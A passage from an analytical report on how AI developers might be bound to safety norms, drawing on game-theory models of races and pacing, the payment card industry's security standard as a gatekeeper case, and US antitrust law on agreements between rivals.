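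This makes a good record of compliance hard to interpret. Countries mostly keep the treaties they sign, and some scholars take this as evidence that enforcement is unnecessary. The political scientist George Downs and two colleagues, whose argument Barrett discusses, thought that countries comply so well because they avoid agreements deep enough to need enforcing. Finus noted, for example, that almost all countries signed the 1992 Framework Convention on climate change, which set no specific obligations to cut emissions, while only 38 accepted emission ceilings under the Kyoto Protocol five years later.

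Still, a shallow agreement can be the better choice. In the ten-firm example, three firms following the full norm produce a total gain of 90. If costs and benefits fell in proportion, all ten firms would produce the same gain by following a norm three-tenths as demanding. Weakening the norm wouldn't by itself bring in the other seven, because the ratio of cost to benefit would stay the same. But real firms and countries differ, and a modest target can spread the burden more evenly.

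Finus reported simulations of emissions agreements using a model that divides the world into 12 regions. No coalition was stable when its members chose the emission cuts that were best for them as a group and no region paid another to take part. The results improved when each member proposed a uniform percentage cut and the coalition adopted the lowest proposal.

| Rule for choosing emission cuts | Largest stable coalition | Global emission cut | Gain over no cooperation, as a share of the possible gain |
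|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | None | 4.6% | 0% |
| Lowest proposal | European Union, China, India and a large "rest of the world" group | 6.8% | 19% |
| Lowest proposal, with trading of emission quotas | United States, Japan, European Union, China and India | 8.4% | 34% |

The least demanding rule did best, but it achieved only about a third of the possible gain. Finus warned against reading much into the exact figures, but the pattern matches Nordhaus' climate club, which also did worse when its requirements were too strict. In the simulations, separate agreements between similar regions also did better than a single agreement open to all, provided each group could turn applicants away.

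Supporters of this view therefore give little weight to long lists of signatories. They would ask whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, or the 2023 White House accord on AI, changed what its signatories did.

### Models of an AI race

What a firm loses by restraint doesn't depend on what others do in the treaty examples, but in a race it depends on how fast its rivals are moving. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how careful to be. Skimping on safety makes a team more likely to win. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger. Telling teams how far along their rivals are can also increase it, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skimp. Since each team decides only once, it can't reward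 a rival for restraint or respond when a rival rushes.

The size of the danger can change the kind of game developers are playing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple version with two developers. Two careful developers earn 59 each. A reckless developer that escapes disaster earns 121.6 against a careful rival and 68 against another reckless one. A careful developer with a reckless rival earns 5.4. Both developers are reckless when the chance that recklessness ends in disaster is below about 52%, and both are careful when it is above about 92%. Between those thresholds, each does best by doing what the other does.

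### Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled a race in which firms react to each other as it goes on. They asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government telling them to.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may happen at any time, and the chance per unit of time (the hazard) grows as capability rises further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms ignore any other harm it does, and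 Fudenberg and Koh noted that pacing would be easier to sustain if they took that harm into account.

Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*. If the two start level at the threshold and both keep pace with it forever, the value of each firm, as a multiple of its starting profit, is:

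1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

If both race forever, it is:

1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *h*)

Here *h* is the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would be as bad for the firms as the growing one they actually face. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when:

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *r* is 3, *g* is one half and *h* is 0.9. Pacing is then worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345. The firms would prefer to pace together at any effective hazard above 0.5.

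Firms can prefer a joint slowdown and still fail to reach it. When both slow down, each recovers part of its lost growth because its rival has slowed too, but a leader that slows alone recovers none. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by changing course alone, until the effective hazard passes a higher cutoff of (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 1.0 in the example.

| Effective hazard in the example | What both firms would prefer | What can last |
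|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing together | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Pacing together | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing together | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff matches the payoff comparison because a firm that races earns at least the joint-racing payoff, whatever its rival does. It would therefore never pace for a lower payoff.

At an effective hazard of 0.9, the firms are in the middle region and could get stuck racing. Fudenberg and Koh considered a firm that is slightly ahead and slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing all along. This small loss is enough to keep the leader racing if it expects the rival not to slow down in return.

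Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. If *g* were 0.9, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The starting position also matters, so the same game can lead to pacing if the firms begin early and to racing if they begin late. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

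### Hidden capabilities, and a third firm

A firm can't easily see what its rival has built but not released. Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed lag between building a model and releasing it, and assumed that profits and risk depend only on released models. A firm that cheats can then race for the whole lag before its rival notices, and by then it has a lead that it keeps even if the rival races as fast as it can.

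In the example, suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capabilities are above the threshold. With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, less than the 0.40 from pacing. As the lag grows, the value of cheating rises toward 0.417. It passes 0.40 at a lag of about 0.61, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the lag is longer than that, pacing collapses. Pacing can survive a lag of any length only above the higher cutoff, and even then the firms might race instead.

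Fudenberg and Koh suggested that resident evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. If so, a norm of letting evaluators in would make a pacing norm easier to keep, as well as making the inspected company safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result on information seems to conflict with this, but the teams in their model had no chance to respond to what they learned. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar argument about agreements between countries, which should be more stable if a defector can't build a large lead before the others react.

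The model has only two firms, so it can't show how large a coalition must be. Either both pace or there is no coalition, and no firm can stay outside and benefit from the restraint of others. Barrett warned that dilemmas with three players are very different from those with two. If each firm that restrains itself loses 10 but gives every firm, including itself, 6, two firms on their own would cooperate fully and each gain 2. A third firm would gain 12 by staying out and 8 by joining, so it would stay out.

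In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard also depends only on the most capable firm, so the weakest-link problem would return in a larger industry. Both firms in the model know the hazard, whereas real developers disagree about it. A developer that put the effective hazard at 0.3 would value racing at 0.43 and pacing at 0.40, so it would race even if its rivals were sure it was wrong.

### Whether only the state can bind a holdout

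People who expect voluntary coalitions to stay small or weak usually conclude that only a state can bind a holdout. Barrett noted that players can cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if a third party enforces their agreement. Countries have no such enforcer, but a state can play that role for companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the argument to AI. One careless developer could devastate the industry, yet each has a strong incentive to cut corners and leave most of the cost to its competitors. A law requiring all developers to carry insurance could push them into a shared system of safety rules, and might even raise their profits.

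A law can also backfire. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied a company that creates a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for customers. Both can invest in making the final product safer, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 4, the companies split this equally, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds.

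| Minimum safety required by law | Added by creator | Added by specialist | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Final product at least 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Creator's model at least 1.5, final product at least 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

A weak rule for the specialist alone makes the product less safe than no rule. The creator knows that the specialist must reach 1.8, so it stops investing and keeps its half of the revenue. Rules for both companies leave both better off. Neither would have invested 1.5 voluntarily, because each would have paid the full cost of the extra safety and received only half of the revenue. The law works as a commitment device because each company can count on the other to invest. Laufer and colleagues modeled a supplier and its customer, so the result doesn't apply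 directly to rival developers, but it shows how companies might sensibly lobby for a rule that they wouldn't follow alone.

But national laws stop at the border, so governments face the same problem of voluntary agreement among themselves. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, and warned that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may not be credible.

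One reply to the whole view is that the danger from AI may be large enough to give each developer reason to hold back even if others don't. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) examines two developers deciding whether to let AI systems improve themselves. Suppose each developer that goes ahead gains 1 and imposes an expected loss of *r* on both. If *r* is 0.25, both go ahead and are better off. If it is 0.75, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both go ahead and end up worse off. If it is 1.5, neither goes ahead, even if the other does.

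That last result assumes that each developer's system adds to the total risk. If one system is enough to create the whole danger, a second adds nothing. With *r* at 1.5, each developer then holds back as long as the other does, but once one has gone ahead, the other no longer has a reason to hold back. Shared danger therefore supports restraint most reliably when each developer adds a lot to it. The developers also have to believe that the danger is real.

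The other reply is that a coalition can back up voluntary restraint with penalties for outsiders or benefits reserved for members. In the first ten-firm example, an outsider gains 6 by staying out of the coalition of three, and still gains 6 if the coalition grows, so any penalty above 6 would bring in all seven outsiders. Barrett accepted that sanctions can create a tipping point for joining. Carraro and Siniscalco suggested tying membership to a benefit that outsiders can't share, such as joint research. Members may then want to keep out some willing applicants, though, because the benefit gives them no advantage over other firms once every firm has it.

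Coalition members must still be willing to impose the penalty. Each member gains 4 when a holdout gives in, so it might accept a loss of up to 4 to impose a penalty that was sure to work, but it has no reason to keep imposing one that has failed. Barrett thought that trade sanctions were credible in the ozone case mainly because of *leakage*, the movement of a restricted activity from members to outsiders. Members that stood to lose production to outsiders had their own reason to block trade with them. An AI coalition that is losing customers to a holdout has a similar motive, but can act on it only if the coalition controls something the holdout needs.

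## The view that control of access matters more than numbers: the payment card standard

A coalition may not have to be large if it is a *gatekeeper*, a body that controls access to something firms can't do without. People who emphasize gatekeepers think the number of developers that accept a norm matters little, because one gatekeeper that insists on the norm can bind firms that never agreed to it. Their best example is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, the card networks' rules for protecting card data.

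In the ten-developer example, it took seven complying developers to bind an eighth. Suppose a single supplier provides something worth 100 to each developer and cuts off anyone who refuses the norm. The penalty is 100 even if no other developer complies, far above the compliance cost of 10. But if a second supplier sells the same thing without conditions, a refuser can switch, and the penalty shrinks to the cost of switching. Gatekeepers that can replace one another therefore need a coalition of their own, usually including nearly all of them. They also face the free-riding problem, since a lax gatekeeper gains the business that strict ones turn away. However, only a handful of firms has to solve it, rather than a whole industry.

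### From separate programs to one standard

Visa started its own security program for cardholder data in 2001. Other brands did too, so a shop that accepted several cards could face several sets of rules. According to IAPP (2007), an association of privacy professionals, Visa and Mastercard introduced the common standard in 2004, and it took effect on June 30, 2005. In September 2006, American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB joined them in founding the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it. In its announcement, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006), the council invited merchants and banks to comment on drafts and to stand for an advisory board. The five brands kept ownership, which they share equally, according to the council's *Founding Members*.

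The card brands probably found a common standard fairly easy to agree on. It meant common audits, which lowered costs for everybody, and each brand kept its own enforcement program, so none had to rely on another to punish violators. A brand also had little to gain from being lax, because a large shop's customers carry different cards and the shop needs to accept all the main ones whatever their rules.

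### How the rules reach a shop

Merchants have no contract with Visa or Mastercard. *Paymentech, L.L.C. versus Landry's Incorporated*, an appeals court opinion by Duncan (2023), describes how banks connect them. Issuing banks give cards to consumers, and *acquiring banks*, or acquirers, process card payments for merchants. Visa and Mastercard have contracts with both kinds of bank, and acquirers have contracts with merchants. Each contract incorporates the card brands' rules, including the security standard, so a merchant that ignores the standard breaches its contract with its acquirer.

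When a merchant fails to comply with the standard, the card brands charge the merchant's bank, known as the acquirer. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data* makes acquirers responsible for their merchants' compliance and for paying any charges, which they then recover from the merchant if their contract allows it. Merchants can switch acquirers but not card brands, so without the charges an acquirer could attract merchants by never asking about security.

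How much a merchant has to prove depends on its size. Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI* groups merchants into four levels by their annual number of Mastercard and Maestro transactions.

| Level | Transactions a year | What the merchant completes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Full annual assessment |
| 2 | More than 1 million, up to 6 million | Annual questionnaire, in some cases with a qualified assessor |
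| 3 | More than 20,000 online, up to 1 million | Annual questionnaire |
| 4 | All others | Annual questionnaire |

Merchants at every level must follow the standard, but Mastercard requires proof only from those in the top two levels, who are few enough to watch closely. According to the trade publication Digital Transactions, Visa had 326 Level 1 merchants in the United States at the end of 2007, and they accounted for half of its volume.

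A breach brings a separate charge, usually much larger than the fine for missing paperwork. According to the Texas judge Sudderth in *Visa Inc. v. Sally Beauty Holdings, Inc.*, Visa imposes this charge if the merchant was violating the standard in a way that could have helped the hackers and the losses are large enough. Visa then bills the acquirer about $2.50 to $7.00 for each eligible card account at risk, plus an amount for the extra counterfeit fraud on those accounts. The money goes to the issuing banks, which federal law requires to cover their customers' fraud losses.

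A breach that began in 2014 exposed about 180,000 cards used at the restaurant and casino company Landry's. Investigators found that the company hadn't required two-factor authentication for remote access to its network. After an appeal, Visa and Mastercard charged its bank about $20 million, or roughly $110 per card, and Duncan's court held Landry's responsible for the bill.

### Visa's push of 2006 to 2008

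The contracts alone did not get most merchants to comply. Visa (2008) reported that about 12% of the largest U.S. merchants had validated compliance in March 2006, nine months after the standard took effect. Visa was already fining acquirers, but the fines totaled only $3.4 million in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006, according to the trade news site insideARM.

In December 2006 Visa announced a $20 million budget to reward acquirers whose merchants complied, as American Banker's *Visa Offers Compliance Awards* reported. From October 2007, acquirers would get Visa's lower fee rates only on sales by compliant merchants. Visa also set deadlines and new fines. The largest merchants had until September 30, 2007, to validate their compliance, after which Visa fined their acquirers $25,000 a month for each one that had not. For mid-sized merchants the deadline was the end of 2007 and the monthly fine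 was $5,000.

The next table follows the largest merchants, using Visa's figures as reported by IAPP, American Banker, Digital Transactions and Schuman's *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing* (2008). The last row comes from American Banker's *No Dramatic Change In Merchant PCI Compliance*.

| Date | Largest U.S. merchants with validated compliance |
|---|---|
| March 2006 | About 12% |
| Later in 2006 | 22% |
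| December 2006, when Visa announced the program | 36% |
| End of March 2007 | 35% |
| Mid-2007 | About 40% |
| September 30, 2007, the deadline | 65% |
| End of 2007 | 77% |
| A later count | 96% |

Compliance didn't rise in the first three months after the announcement, although the retailer TJX revealed a major theft of customer data in January 2007. It rose by about 25 percentage points between the middle of the year and the deadline. This suggests that the deadline and the money attached to it mattered more than alarm about TJX. But security projects take months, and some of the merchants that finished in September may have started because of the breach. Compliance among mid-sized merchants also rose quickly, from 15% to 62% during 2007.

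Visa did not carry out its threats in full. eWeek's *Visa Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats* reported that Visa softened its terms as the deadline approached because compliance was still so low. The number of compliant merchants therefore mattered even though Visa controlled access, since a threat of exclusion is easier to believe when there are few merchants left to exclude. If Visa had cut off every large merchant without validated compliance in March 2006, it would have lost about 44% of its U.S. volume, assuming those merchants were of average size. The loss would have been about 12% by the end of 2007, and only 2% at 96% compliance.

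### A retailer that refuses

Suppose a retailer handles 10 million Visa transactions a year, averaging $50 each, and decides in 2008 to ignore the standard. Complying would cost it $2 million a year. The amounts below are illustrative, except for the fine.

1. The retailer's bank asks for the annual assessment and doesn't get it. Visa fines the bank $25,000 a month, and the bank passes on the $300,000 a year.
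2. The bank loses the lower fee rates and passes that on too. If the difference is 0.1% on sales of $500 million, the retailer pays another $500,000.
3. Hackers may get in. If there is a 5% chance each year of a breach that leads to a $15 million charge, the expected cost is $750,000. A compliant retailer could also be hacked, but it would have grounds to avoid the charge.
4. The bank may stop processing the retailer's cards altogether.

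The first three costs come to $1.55 million, so the retailer would still refuse. The possibility of losing card payments changes its decision. If losing them would cost it $50 million in profit, a 1% chance adds $500,000 in expected costs, and the total of $2.05 million exceeds the cost of complying. Exclusion can therefore bind a merchant even if it almost never happens, provided the merchant believes it could.

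The fines have not grown much since 2008. Mastercard's *SPME Manual*, its security rules for merchants as of February 2025, sets maximum charges of $25,000, $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000 for a large merchant's first four violations in a year, a total of $375,000, compared with Visa's $300,000 in 2008. The manual also lists termination as a possible consequence. A merchant that loses its bank can look for another, but banks can check it against MATCH, Mastercard's system for identifying high-risk merchants (Mastercard, 2025).

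### Staying compliant after the assessment

Merchants found it easier to pass the annual assessment than to stay compliant between assessments. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, often checks them several months before the formal assessment. Nearly all of the organizations it studied had passed a previous assessment. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* gives the share that still had every required control in place and the average share of controls that were missing.

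| Year | Fully compliant at the interim check | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Only one organization in seven was fully compliant in 2023, but the average organization lacked less than a twentieth of the controls, a smaller share than in most earlier years. The most common failure was in regular testing of systems and networks. Verizon thought the work of moving to a new version of the standard had probably contributed to the drop in full compliance.

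The recent samples also seem to be small. Verizon was adding about 400 assessments a year in the 2010s, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*, but the percentages it published for 2022 and 2023 fit samples of only about 34 and 63 organizations. Still, full compliance at the interim check never rose much above half. The card brands got merchants to pass a yearly examination but had much less control over what they did the rest of the year.

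They have still been able to keep raising the requirements. The PCI Security Standards Council published version 4.0, a substantial overhaul, in March 2022. A corrected edition, 4.0.1, became the only active version after December 31, 2024, and the new requirements took effect on March 31, 2025, according to the council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2024). The council began work on the next version with a consultation in June and July 2026, announced in its *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard PCI DSS v4.0.1*. A voluntary coalition that made its norm this much more demanding would risk losing members, but a merchant can leave only by no longer accepting cards.

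### Breaches, checklists and lawsuits

Critics of the standard point to breaches at companies that had passed its assessment. The payment processor Heartland disclosed one of the largest card thefts on record in January 2009, and the retailer Target lost data on about 40 million cards in late 2013. Both had passed within the previous year.

Verizon answered that none of the breached organizations it had investigated was fully compliant at the time, according to Information Security Buzz's account of the 2017 report. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nearly half of all the organizations Verizon assessed in 2016 also failed their interim check, and an investigator who knows that hackers got in will probably look harder for faults. The breached organizations also did worse on 10 of the standard's 12 main requirements, which is stronger evidence that the controls do some good.

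Another complaint is that the assessment can turn into box-ticking. An assessor runs more than 300 tests on a large merchant, but the merchant signs a three-page summary with a checkbox for each of the 12 requirements. The beauty-supply chain Sally Beauty signed one in October 2014, between two hacks. An investigator of the second hack concluded that violations of the standard had let the hackers in. A defender would reply that a false signature can be expensive. Visa charged Sally Beauty's bank $14.3 million, which the company had to cover, and Sudderth's court allowed Visa to pursue a fraud claim over the signed statement.

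Merchants also object that the brands write the rules, decide whether a breach qualifies for a charge and hear the appeals. A merchant has trouble challenging this in court because its contract is with its bank. The shoe retailer Genesco sued Visa directly in 2013 over $13.3 million in charges, as Out-Law News (2013) reported. It argued that it had not violated the standard, according to Finextra's *Retailer sues Visa over data breach penalties*. A trial court ordered Visa to repay Sally Beauty, but Sally Beauty lost on appeal.

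In the Landry's case, Duncan set out the brands' argument that the charges estimate real losses and that the brands must pass what they collect to the issuing banks, keeping only a management fee. This answers the suspicion that breach charges are a source of profit, but the brands still aren't neutral, because the issuing banks are their customers.

Merchants have done better against the companies that stand between them and the card brands. After breaches at the retailer Spec's, its payment processor recovered the brands' charges by withholding money from the retailer's daily card sales, eventually $6.2 million. Spec's sued the processor and won, according to Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor*. The case shows that a company that handles a merchant's money can penalize it quickly, leaving the merchant to sue afterward.

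The burden falls hardest on small firms, which have no security staff and little bargaining power. Finextra described a restaurant in Utah, Cisero's, that was fighting $90,000 in fines. For a restaurant with $1 million in annual sales, that would be 9% of revenue.

The brands have responded partly by asking less of smaller merchants. American Banker's *MasterCard Revises Level 2 Merchant PCI Measure* reported that Mastercard had planned to make mid-sized merchants pay for an outside audit by the end of 2010, then made the audit optional. Visa also moved some of the work to software makers. Its *Payment Application Security Mandates* (2007) allowed acquirers to sign up new small merchants from October 2008 only if the merchants complied with the standard or used payment software that met Visa's security requirements. A shop owner could then buy approved software instead of learning about firewalls.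 This probably helped small shops more than a questionnaire would, and there were far fewer software makers than shops for Visa to check.

### Charging fraud to the less secure side

Cards with chips are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe, but shops had to buy new terminals to read them. Until October 2015, the issuing bank usually bore the loss when a counterfeit card was used in a U.S. store. The card brands then moved the loss to the merchant's side if the card has a chip and the shop's terminal can't read it. An issuer that hasn't provided a chip still pays.

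This incentive is simpler than the security standard because nobody has to inspect the shop or prove that it was careless. The shop can compare the price of a terminal with the fraud it expects. A jeweler would probably upgrade at once, while a sandwich shop might sensibly wait. Refusing also becomes more expensive as others comply, since thieves with copied cards will look for the shops that still swipe them. The gatekeepers' rule therefore creates some of the pressure that supporters of the critical-mass view expect from a large number of adopters.

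The brands also lowered the cost of complying. Visa waives the yearly proof of compliance for eligible merchants that run at least 75% of their transactions through chip terminals or similarly secure technology, and Mastercard has a similar exemption.

But the method works only for losses that somebody can measure and trace to one side. Chip terminals don't prevent fraud in online sales. Merchants brought an antitrust suit against four card networks over the change. All four settled while denying wrongdoing, and PYMNTS reported that Discover and American Express paid a combined $32.2 million.

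### What gave the card brands their power

The card brands were few enough to agree on a standard, but it mattered more that a shop could not substitute one brand for another. A shop that accepted only Mastercard could not take a card payment from a customer who carried only Visa. Visa could therefore push shops toward the standard even when other brands did less.

AI developers also depend on a small number of chip and cloud suppliers. But they can often replace one supplier's computing power with another's, so a single strict supplier would achieve little. These suppliers are more like the acquiring banks than like Visa. The banks compete for the same merchants, and Visa had to hold them all to one rule.

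The card networks also had their own reasons to enforce the standard. Because a law protected cardholders, the networks' issuing banks paid for fraud that resulted from a merchant's carelessness. The private standard thus depended partly on a public rule about who bears losses. A company that supplies an AI developer has no similar losses to recover. It earns money from the developer now and would share the harm from a disaster with everyone else. Insurers would be an exception, since they would owe money after an accident.

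Detection was easy, at least for the things the card brands chose to check. An assessor can see whether a firewall exists, and fraud tends to reveal stolen card numbers. Compliance with some AI norms is similarly easy to check, since an outside evaluator knows whether a developer has given it access. Pacing is harder to check because of the lag between building a model and releasing it. The card brands could also wait for a breach and charge for it afterward, because the merchant usually stayed in business and could pay. That would not work for an AI accident whose damage exceeded everything the developer owned.

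Refusing the standard also gained a merchant very little beyond the money it saved. Hardly anyone chooses a store by its card security, so a retailer that refused didn't win customers from those that complied. A penalty slightly above the $2 million cost of complying was therefore enough to bind the retailer in the example. With pacing, the penalty would also have to outweigh the business that a refuser takes from slower rivals, so a gatekeeper would need much more power to enforce pacing than a norm that gives refusers no competitive advantage.

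Visa lost fees whenever it excluded a shop, which made it reluctant to exclude many. An AI developer that could cut off a rival's access to chips or customers might gain from doing so. Its threat would be easier to believe than Visa's, but the rival would have good reason to doubt that safety was the motive.

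## The view that leading developers should not have the power to bind rivals

A coalition strong enough to bind holdouts to a good norm could also bind them to a useless one, because the condition *P* − *F* ≥ *C* does not depend on whether the norm makes anyone safer. In the ten-developer example, a coalition of eight could make the other two follow any rule that cost them 10 each, even if the rule protected nobody. People who take this view may well agree with today's safety norms, but they object to competitors having this power over each other, because the companies deciding what counts as safe would gain whenever a rival fell behind.

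### How a safety norm can become a moat

The simplest danger is a rule that small developers can't afford. Suppose four large developers have revenue of $50 billion each, ten small ones have $400 million each, and a norm requires everyone to spend $200 million a year on tests. That is 0.4% of a large developer's revenue and half of a small one's. If the small developers close and the large ones divide the lost $4 billion in sales equally, keeping 30% as profit, each large developer gains $300 million, or $100 million after paying for the tests. It would therefore want the norm even if the tests never found anything. Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*.

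A slowdown can protect leading developers even if it doesn't require expensive testing. A developer that slows down alone gives up its lead, so its decision is hard to call selfish. But if it can make all its rivals slow down too, it keeps its lead and spends less on defending it.

Critics have a much stronger case against a norm that limits how fast developers improve their models than against one that caps how capable the models can be. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and a follower's is 60. If the norm limits every developer to a gain of 10 a year, the follower stays 40 behind for as long as the norm lasts. If the norm instead stops everyone at 110 until safety research catches up, a follower gaining 20 a year draws level in two and a half years. Meta, whose models trailed the leaders', had a clear commercial reason to distrust a limit on the rate of improvement, whatever it thought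 about safety.

Leading developers could also choose which dangers the norms address. For example, they could require every developer to be able to withdraw any model on demand. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so this reasonable-sounding rule would ban every developer that publishes its models for download, including those whose models are too weak to be dangerous. Any norm that slowed development more than safety required would also deprive users of useful products or delay them.

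Supporters of coalitions can fairly reply that a norm can exempt small developers, and that Meta, the most prominent holdout in September, was not small. They can add that customers' losses are not the only ones that count, because a disaster would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer. This last reply supports having somebody restrain AI developers, but it doesn't show that their competitors should do it.

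### What the critics of 2026 objected to

If Zuckerberg is right that liability and self-interest already make each lab careful, coordination adds little, and even a modest risk of abuse would be a reason to avoid it. The argument assumes a developer could pay for the damage it might do, which is doubtful for the worst accidents.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, was more worried about motives. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported his remark on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He called this his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Anyone who expects regulatory capture would worry about this combination, because regulation can burden small rivals while an exemption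 lets large companies plan together.

The Trump administration later described AI companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about the exemption, which would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked only for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations.

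Former FTC chair Lina Khan also opposed self-policing, saying that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She asked Congress to help regulate AI, whereas President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". The critics agree that AI companies shouldn't police themselves but disagree about whether the state should do it instead. Rejecting both would leave a developer that refuses the norms free to do as it likes.

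### How US courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a court first looks for an agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a developer that decides on its own to pause hasn't made an agreement, even under strong public pressure.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement *per se*, meaning without considering the companies' reasons. These include price fixing and agreements to limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, and the companies can respond by showing that it benefits competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefits.

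A pause looks a lot like a limit on output, because developers agree to stop making and releasing products. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits outright. But it applied the rule of reason to college teams' limit on televised football games, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. The colleges still lost. AI developers would find it harder to persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, since they can clearly make models without agreeing on anything.

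Under the rule of reason, a safety defense may not count at all. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ethics code's ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers competing on price would do shoddy and dangerous work. The argument was serious, but the Supreme Court called it a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A court can consider whether an agreement makes competition work better, but not whether competition is too dangerous for the industry.

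That is very nearly the argument for pacing. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall on outsiders, but it would be risky for a developer to rely on this. A shared test is easier to defend. If customers can't tell which models are safe, a common test helps them compare models and gives developers more reason to compete on safety. This benefits competition, so even the engineers' case does not rule it out.

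### Boycotts and captured standards

The Supreme Court has considered a coalition that bound its holdouts. In the 1930s, the members of the Fashion Originators' Guild designed and made dresses. Other firms copied their designs, which the law didn't protect, so the members refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. In 1936 they made more than 60% of the country's more expensive dresses and over 38% of a wider range that included cheaper ones. More than 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, over half of them only because of the threat of being cut off. The Guild circulated red cards naming the shops that refused.

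The Guild's boycott enforced its norm well, with a far smaller share of the market than some models of voluntary coalitions require, but it was illegal. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order to stop it and refused to consider whether it was a reasonable response to copying. The Court objected that the Guild had set itself up as a private government, with its own rules and tribunals.

The Court has since become less strict about weaker groups. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court said that judges should not condemn such an expulsion outright unless the group has market power or exclusive access to something that a firm needs to compete. This test favored the cooperative, because the expelled shop could buy its supplies elsewhere. An AI coalition that controls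 the supply of chips would be in a weaker position, because it comes close to being the kind of group the Court described.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of plastic pipe for electrical wiring wanted a fire-safety association to approve the pipe in its model code, which many governments adopt as law. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, and it lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers said that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, and they had followed the letter of the association's rules. A jury still awarded the plastic pipe maker $3.8 million in damages, before tripling, and the Supreme Court refused to treat packing the meeting as protected lobbying.

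*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows that a fair vote on a standard isn't enough if rivals control its interpretation. Hydrolevel sold a new safety device for boilers. An official of the dominant manufacturer sat on the society's boiler committee and helped arrange a letter implying that the device was unsafe. His company's sales staff then showed the letter to customers. The Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name. An AI standards body would face the same risk because it would probably have to recruit many of its experts from the leading developers.

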